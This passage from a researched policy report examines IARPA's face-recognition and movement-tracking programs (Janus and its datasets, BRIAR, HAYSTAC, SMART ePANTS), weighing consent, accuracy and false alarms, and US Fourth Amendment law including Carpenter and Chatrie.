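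Noblis also had a scientific reason for choosing a wide range of people. *IARPA Janus Benchmark* (2018), the paper that introduced IJB-C, presents variety of occupation and geographic origin as a way to represent the world's population better. This variety also matters for civil liberties, because software tested on a narrow group can misidentify people outside it, and police have arrested Black men for crimes they did not commit after false matches. Noblis could have achieved the same variety without secrecy by writing to the people it chose, most of whom were easy to find, and replacing those who refused. The manual's legal notice also describes everyone in the dataset as "celebrities and Internet personalities", although the paper presents avoiding "celebrity-only" media as a strength.

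Some researchers argue that without shared datasets, only companies such as Google and Facebook, which hold billions of users' photos, could build good systems. Karl Ricanek of the University of North Carolina Wilmington, who has published two face datasets, told the Financial Times that he worried more about those companies than about the government. The argument has some force against a monopoly, but it does not address the use of people's photos without their consent.

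### Reuse abroad and the end of distribution

The Financial Times found that academics in 21 countries, including China, Russia, Israel and Turkey, had cited the IJB datasets. Companies had used them too, including NEC of Japan, which supplies police forces in the United States, Britain and India, and SenseTime, which sells face recognition to the Chinese police. In 2018 an academic at China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's top military body, worked on a project that used IJB-A and other datasets to analyse people in crowds. The team suggested applications including group behaviour analysis and "person re-identification", which means tracking the same person from one camera to another.

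This is good evidence of dual use, since an American intelligence agency had paid for data that helped a Chinese military university with research on watching crowds. It is weaker evidence of harm, because SenseTime and the university had other data, and a citation does not show that the IJB images made any deployed system more accurate. York told the newspaper that she was shocked more by how people were using her image than by the fact that they were using it.

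Other institutions reacted to the newspaper's reporting in 2019. Microsoft, Duke and Stanford took down face datasets, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. The IJB datasets stayed available for almost four more years. NIST stopped distributing all three on 14 March 2023, one week after *The Washington Post* published a long report on Janus, and gave no reason on its website. Researchers who already had copies could keep working with them, though the terms for IJB-A forbade passing the data on without NIST's written permission.

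### What the ACLU's lawsuit brought out

The *Post* report, which Common Dreams (2023) quotes at length, drew on thousands of pages that the ACLU had obtained by suing the FBI under the Freedom of Information Act. FBI scientists had worked with the program's leaders and academic researchers to design and test software for "truly unconstrained" images from street and subway cameras. In a 2019 presentation, IARPA's program manager described a goal of "scaling to support millions of subjects", far beyond the target of at least 10,000 that Burge had set for the final phase. The team had trained one version to identify faces more than half a mile away. These aims and training conditions do not establish how often the software was right at that distance or on that scale. IARPA made the more modest public claim that Janus had produced algorithms twice as accurate as the systems the government most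 often used.

The *Post* described a staged exercise. In 2017 researchers paid dozens of volunteers to act out everyday scenes at a Defense Department training site made to look like a hospital, a subway station, a market and a school. Cameras, including one on a drone, recorded thousands of videos and images. Some coverage went further than the documents. The headline of Gizmodo's *The FBI Tested Facial Recognition Software on Americans for Years* could easily lead readers to think that the bureau had scanned unsuspecting people in the street, and PetaPixel's *FBI Tested 'Truly Unconstrained' Facial Recognition Software on Americans* (2023) repeated the idea. A Daily Caller summary, reprinted as The Daily BS's *Pentagon, FBI Collaborated on AI Facial Recognition Tech for Federal Agencies* (2023), put the number of volunteers in the thousands, perhaps by confusing it with the number of recordings.

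The headline has some basis, however, because the benchmarks included pictures of York and other Americans who did not know researchers were testing software on them. Those people have a real grievance, but the pictures had already been published, and using them is different from secretly filming people on their way to work.

### Where the technology went

The public record documents two transfers of Janus technology.

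The Army Research Laboratory received the University of Maryland's Janus software in 2020. *Accelerating Image Recognition Using High Performance Computing* (2023) describes how the laboratory retrained it on military face records. The full collection held 24.3 million images of 7.8 million people, and the largest training run used images of 2.3 million of them. Staff replaced people's identities with anonymous codes. The people were mostly men from a limited geographical area, but that description doesn't establish who they were or whether anyone had asked for their consent. The consent problem here involves far more people than the one in IJB-C.

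After retraining, the best new models ranked the right person first more than 99 per cent of the time on photographs held back from the same military collection, against about 96 per cent for Maryland's version. Unexpectedly, they generally did worse than Maryland's on the unposed faces of IJB-C. The military pictures resembled driving licence photos, so the laboratory had improved the software for the kind of image that face recognition already handled best. The paper lists visual surveillance as a possible use, but its results give little support to the fear that software can pick anyone out of a crowd.

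The other transfer was to Horus, a face search tool, and accounts of it conflict. Techdirt's *FBI, Defense Department Worked Together To Develop Facial Recognition Tech For Drones* reports that IARPA funded both Janus and Horus. Biometric Update's *US allegedly developing domestic biometric surveillance; opposition mounts* calls Horus the FBI's tool. Gizmodo and The Daily BS, which follow the *Post* more closely, mention IARPA only as the funder of Janus. Both report that the Pentagon's Combating Terrorism Technical Support Office received the version of Horus that contained Janus's work. The Daily BS adds that this office shares military technology with civilian police and that, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), at least six federal agencies were using Horus by May 2022.

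In 2020 DHS asked for a gang-tracking application that would work with the "Noblis Horus facial recognition system", according to Biometric Update's *Feds want to apply face recognition, data analysis to transnational gangs*. The name suggests that Noblis built or supplied Horus. The best-supported account is that IARPA paid for Janus, Noblis put Janus's results into Horus, and the Pentagon office received the tool and other agencies used it. It remains unclear who paid for Horus, and little evidence supports calling it the FBI's.

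The request is also relevant to the criticism that the research drifts from foreign to domestic use. DHS wanted the application so that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could identify gang members around Washington, D.C. It is not publicly known whether ICE ever received it, but a domestic law enforcement agency was planning to use Horus in the year Janus ended. No comparable document exists for OSI or Mercury.

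### The responses

Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told the *Post* that using the technology for mass surveillance in the United States would be a "nightmare scenario", because the government could track as many people as it liked for as long as it liked. Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Gizmodo that agencies could follow people across whole cities with a small number of cameras. Both were describing what a finished system might allow. Cahn also called such tracking unconstitutional, and the same question arises with IARPA's later work on identifying people at long range. Meg Foster of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology was still concerned even though the program had ended. In her view, the documents showed that the government builds surveillance technology first and considers the consequences later, while wrongful arrests from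 face recognition accumulate.

Erik Learned-Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who had worked on Janus, told the *Post* that a question had always been at the back of his mind: "What does the intelligence community really want to do with this stuff?" Federal officials had tried to distinguish between what they meant to use at home and what they meant to use abroad, according to one of the academics on the project, but nothing in the software enforces that distinction.

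The FBI said it was committed to using face recognition responsibly. An IARPA spokeswoman said the agency focused on developing technology, not on how others applied it. That answer is unsatisfying in the case of Janus, because IARPA supported the program's transition with extra research until July 2020.

### Face recognition in 2026

The ACLU's outside lawyers described its lawsuit as ongoing in 2023, in Mondaq's *Rich May Helps Shed Light on Federal Law Enforcement's Role*. The ACLU's case page (2019) lists the complaint and its exhibits, and no later ruling or settlement appears to be public.

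On the day of the *Post* report, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and other Democrats reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. The bill would have stopped federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance, such as gait analysis, until Congress passed a law allowing it. It would also have let people sue over violations and put financial pressure on states and cities to do the same. The bill lapsed in January 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed any general limit on the government's use of face recognition since.

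Internal rules have filled little of the gap. In 2023 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that only three of the seven law enforcement agencies it reviewed had face recognition policies that addressed civil liberties. DHS issued a department-wide directive that September, then removed the text from its website in February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*.

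Agencies use the technology in public, including on protesters. Six of them told the GAO in 2021 that they had run it on images of the unrest and protests that followed George Floyd's murder. ICE officers now carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people and helps establish their immigration status. EPIC (2025) and other groups wrote to the DHS privacy officer about the app in November 2025. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that agents had used the department's face images when detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. In 2026 the department's privacy officer approved Helix, a Secret Service system that combines camera footage, face recognition and licence plate data around sites such as the White House (FedScoop, 2026). According to HSToday's *DHS Privacy Assessment Reveals Scope of Secret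 Service HELIX Surveillance System*, the published assessment does not specify who the Secret Service can monitor or how long it can keep the data.

The evidence does not show that these systems resulted from Janus. NEC supplies the software behind Mobile Fortify, according to Biometric Update's *DHS* news page, and is one of the companies that had used the IJB datasets. IARPA's data could therefore have helped NEC test a predecessor of the app, but this is only a possibility. DHS has used Horus, but no public document appears to show that anything from Horus went into Mobile Fortify or Helix.

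## Identifying people from a distance and detecting unusual movement: BRIAR and HAYSTAC

Janus made software better at recognising faces in ordinary pictures, but the software still needed a usable view of the face. In November 2021 IARPA began Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), a four-year program for situations without such a view. It aimed to identify people from up to 1,000 metres away, or from a drone or watchtower, by combining the face with body shape and gait.

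Ericson (2020), the program's first manager, listed four missions for BRIAR in *Biometric Recognition & Identification at Altitude & Range (BRIAR)*: counterterrorism, protecting critical infrastructure, protecting troops and border security. Much border security work takes place on American soil, so BRIAR's stated purposes allowed for domestic use from the start.

### Why the face is not enough

In January 2021 IARPA told bidders that at one kilometre a face would be roughly 20 pixels wide and a whole body about 200 pixels tall. Moving air between the camera and the person also bends the light, blurring and distorting the picture. A drone may get only a brief, steep view of someone's head, but developers have trained most face recognition software on pictures taken from near eye level. Ericson noted that many methods of enhancing the image first make recognition worse.

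Gait and body shape are easier to recognise at low resolution, but people walk differently in different shoes, on different ground or when they are unwell. Body proportions are more stable but harder to measure from far away. Ericson cited an older study in which NIST researchers used 12 body measurements from 3D scans. With simulated errors of about 9 millimetres, they ranked the right person first among 3,400 people about 83 per cent of the time. A drone's video gives much rougher measurements than a scanner does.

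A BRIAR system finds and follows a person in the video, tries to undo the distortion, and turns the face, body shape and gait into numerical descriptions. It then combines these and compares the result with a gallery of known people. IARPA had volunteers wear at least two outfits so that software could not identify them by their clothing alone.

The targets show how much IARPA expected the body to add.

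| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest conditions | 500 m or a 30° downward view | 1,000 m or 50° | 1,000 m and 50° |
| False matches allowed when comparing two people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| True matches recognised, whole body (face only) | 85% (70%) | 85% (70%) | 85% (70%) |
| People missed in a gallery search, whole body (face only) | 50% (70%) | 20% (50%) | 20% (50%) |
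| Strangers wrongly identified in that search | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |

The final target for comparing two people was the same as Janus's, but for far worse images. With a gallery of 1,000 people, a system that only just met the search target would still miss one in five of the people it was looking for and wrongly identify about 30 of every 10,000 strangers who passed the camera.

These were goals, and IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025) gives no scores. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which combined all three kinds of evidence and used the complete BRIAR dataset, tested footage with visible faces separately from footage without them. Any single accuracy figure for BRIAR should therefore specify whether faces were visible, because a system can do well on distant faces and badly once people turn away. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (November 2025) still described identification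 from aerial footage as "very challenging, even for humans", which counts against the assumption that a drone can already identify anyone below it.

ODNI's announcement of BRIAR, *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022), listed seven teams working on the whole problem and two on parts of it. By June 2025, IARPA listed only Michigan State University and the company Systems & Technology Research as prime performers. BRIAR was scheduled to run for 48 months and should have ended around November 2025. IARPA does not appear to have published final scores or named any agency that received the software.

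### What the volunteers agreed to

IARPA collected BRIAR's data very differently from the Janus benchmarks. The program's test team and performers recruited volunteers, who consented under plans an ethics board had approved. Ericson planned for about 4,000 people in the development data alone, with a deliberate mix of body types and backgrounds. IARPA expected performers to anonymise the volunteers' identities and restricted the government's datasets to use within BRIAR. Foreign performers could download these datasets only under an approved privacy plan.

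This largely addresses the complaint that Jillian York and others made about IJB-C. But IARPA also told bidders that they could use the Janus datasets, including IJB-C, for development, though it reserved the right to withdraw that permission. Data from people who had never agreed to take part in Janus could therefore have been used in BRIAR as well. IARPA could have avoided this by excluding the older data, though that would have made the researchers' work somewhat harder.

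Volunteers' consent doesn't cover someone who walks under a drone years later and probably won't know it is there. Whole-body recognition also makes masks less protective for protesters, because a mask doesn't hide their height or walk. Albert Fox Cahn's warning about citywide tracking would apply more strongly to a BRIAR system that worked well. No public evidence shows that anyone has used such a system on a protest.

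### How HAYSTAC works

Unlike OSI and Mercury, IARPA's Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization (HAYSTAC) program studies the movement of individuals, though most of them are simulated. It aims to learn what movement is normal for a given place, time and kind of person, so that software can raise an alert when movement departs from that norm. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) argues that changes in movement can be detectable even when the event causing them is hidden. For example, people flee an attack, drivers avoid a damaged bridge, and civil unrest changes daily routines.

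Real location data rarely come with labels for suspicious journeys, so nobody can properly score a detector on them. HAYSTAC avoids this problem with a contest in which some teams simulate the daily life of a city. Others insert particular activities into the simulation, trying to make the movements look ordinary, and rival teams try to find them, with only the testers knowing the answers.

IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025) sets two goals: to identify 80 per cent of anomalous activity, and to generate normal activity that is "only 10% detectable". An intelligence agency could obviously use the second to plan an officer's journeys so that another country's software would not flag them, though IARPA's public description does not mention this use.

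*Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues, 2024) describes an early government test in which testers hid 113 generated trajectories among simulated movements and used nine detectors to look for them. In most cases the detectors found fewer than 40 per cent of the generated trajectories, which met the government's standard at that stage, though many flagged unusual points along a route.

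### Simulated people and real data

The test covered Singapore and the American cities of Knoxville, Los Angeles and San Francisco, whereas OSI and Mercury could not study events in the United States. The 40,000 people in the development data were fictional, but the roads, buildings and population statistics came from real sources. Simulation protects privacy during the research, but the software still first learned normal patterns of movement largely from simulations of American cities.

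A second HAYSTAC dataset is simulated but based on real information. In *NUMOSIM*, Stanford, He and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 180,000 samples from the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, then used it to generate eight weeks of visits by 200,000 imaginary residents of Los Angeles. They planned a Cairo version that would draw on local movement data.

*TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026), a paper funded by IARPA, tested one model on both simulated anomalies and real check-ins by users of the apps Foursquare and Gowalla in Tokyo, Stockholm and Austin. The model used the check-ins to predict where people would go next and which users were friends. The check-ins were public, but the users had not agreed to have them used this way, which raises the same consent problem on a smaller scale. The friendship test also shows that software built to study movement can reveal relationships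 that nobody stated.

### How many alerts would be false

IARPA says it scores HAYSTAC on both detection and false alarms, but its public description gives no target for false alarms. Such a target matters a great deal when the activity of interest is rare.

In an illustration with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000,000 trajectories are of interest. Software that meets the 80 per cent goal finds 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, it produces about 10,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct.

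The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be too pessimistic. On the simulated Los Angeles data, where about 0.19 per cent of people behaved anomalously, Stanford and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the detectors they tried did little better than chance. By May 2026 Hsu and colleagues had reached an F1 score of 0.65, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alerts that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the software would find 65 per cent of the anomalous people and wrongly flag about 0.07 per cent of the rest. The table applies that false-alarm rate to the same million trajectories.

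| | Assumed 1% false-alarm rate | Rate implied by the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories of interest found | 80 | 65 |
| Ordinary trajectories flagged | About 10,000 | About 670 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.8% | About 9% |

This is a large improvement, but the model would still flag about ten ordinary people for each correct alert. Real performance would probably be worse, because Hsu and colleagues tuned the model to the kinds of anomaly in each dataset. The harm from a false alert depends on what follows. An analyst may dismiss it in seconds, or an agency may start looking into the person's life.

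### Privacy for people who behave normally

IARPA claims that HAYSTAC will establish "the scientific foundation connecting data, movement, and the expectation of privacy". It says that modelling normal movement "separates anomalous movement from that which maintains an expectation of privacy".

On a charitable reading, knowing which details make a journey stand out could let an agency ignore the rest and help people learn how much their data reveal. Vice reported that Jack Cooper, the program's first manager, told an audience that going off the grid was no longer realistic because sensors are everywhere. On that view, people have to blend in to keep their privacy.

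Taken literally, though, IARPA's sentence means that people have privacy only if they behave normally. It also omits that software has to examine everyone's movements before it can tell whose are normal, which was the problem with Total Information Awareness.

The anomalies used as examples in the research can have innocent explanations. In one example from Stanford and colleagues, a simulated person who usually spends the day at an elementary school leaves home before two in the morning, spends almost eleven hours at a business and reaches the school in the afternoon. One rule printed by Bavikadi and colleagues treats it as abnormal for someone who works at a hazardous industrial site to go straight from there to a crowded place such as a theatre. A terrorist might do that, but so might a worker going to see a play. Real people might change their routine because they have started a night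 job, are being treated for cancer, have fled a violent partner or are attending their first protest. People with irregular lives would attract more attention for reasons unrelated to any threat.

No civil liberties group appears to have published a detailed critique of HAYSTAC. Public criticism comes mainly from press coverage, and the *Vice* article quoted no outside critic. The article also said that HAYSTAC would pursue projects such as tracking users by their keystrokes, an example from a briefing by Assured Information Security, a company interested in the work. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023) does not list that company among the eight lead contractors.

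By June 2025 IARPA listed only two of the eight, Deloitte and Novateur, and had cut the schedule from four years to 44 months. HAYSTAC would therefore end about the start of 2027 if it began when IARPA announced its launch in May 2023, or somewhat earlier if the contracts began before the announcement. IARPA does not appear to have said whether the program has met its targets or any agency has adopted the results.

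### The law on tracking movements

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and American courts often decide whether a search took place by asking whether the government intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The legal meaning of "expectation of privacy" does not depend on how ordinary someone's behaviour is.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a week of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used, even though a phone company kept the records. The Court declined to rule on shorter periods or on collection for foreign affairs or national security.

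The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject of phone location data in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union during one hour. They then narrowed the list and obtained three users' names. The government argued that obtaining such a short stretch of data was not a search, and that users had given up their privacy by letting Google store the data. The Court rejected both arguments on 29 June 2026.

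Andrew Crocker and Jennifer Lynch of the EFF welcomed the ruling's protection against even short-term tracking (Crocker and Lynch, 2026, *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*). The decision was 6–3, and police can still seek location histories (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*). But a warrant requires probable cause, which would be hard to show for software that searches a whole city's phone records for anything unusual. The ruling therefore makes it much harder for domestic police to use HAYSTAC's methods on data they demand from companies. It offers little to foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect.

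The law on cameras is less settled. *Carpenter* did not call ordinary security cameras into question, and a single sighting of someone in a public street is probably not a search, but prolonged tracking may be. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police program that photographed most of the city from planes, because officers could use the pictures to reconstruct people's movements. Cahn's claim that long-range tracking would be unconstitutional is therefore plausible for sustained surveillance inside the United States, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

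Agencies can also buy location data, which brokers gather from phone apps. In *Chatrie*, police had compelled a company to hand over data, so the case did not settle whether a purchase counts as a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data. ODNI's own advisers warned in a report declassified in 2023 that the government could use purchased data to identify everyone who attended a protest. The next year, ODNI issued a policy framework that called for safeguards on sensitive purchases but not for warrants. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

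The argument for letting agencies buy location data is that the government may buy what anyone else can. That argument is weaker after *Chatrie*, because the Court did not accept that people truly share their location when they use an ordinary phone service. But a purchase still differs from a demand because the broker is willing to sell. Until a court rules on such purchases, they are the easiest way for an agency to run HAYSTAC's methods on data about real Americans.

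This law does little to restrict the research. The Fourth Amendment limits how the government obtains information about people, not what software it develops. Simulated residents have no Fourth Amendment rights, and BRIAR's volunteers consented. An agency could wait until it had a working system to address whether using it was constitutional.

### Sensors in clothing

The SMART ePANTS program, which IARPA announced in August 2023, is developing washable shirts, trousers, socks and underwear that can record sound, video and location. ODNI suggested using them at crime scenes and in arms control inspections. The program's manager, Dawson Cagle, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, told an interviewer that he would rather have had his hands free for ladders and handrails. Annie Jacobsen was concerned about the people such clothing might examine. She asked The Intercept to imagine it detecting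 a chemical on someone's skin, although ODNI had not listed chemical detection among its functions. An inspector can ask who sees her location or health data, even if refusing an employer is difficult, but the person she talks to may not know that her shirt is recording and cannot object. The artist Mac Pierce made a similar point in Popular Science's *The US wants to dress military in smart surveillance apparel*, calling such clothing far more discreet than a surveillance van. These criticisms come from press interviews given before there was a finished garment to examine. The schedule reported in 2023 had the program running until early 2027.
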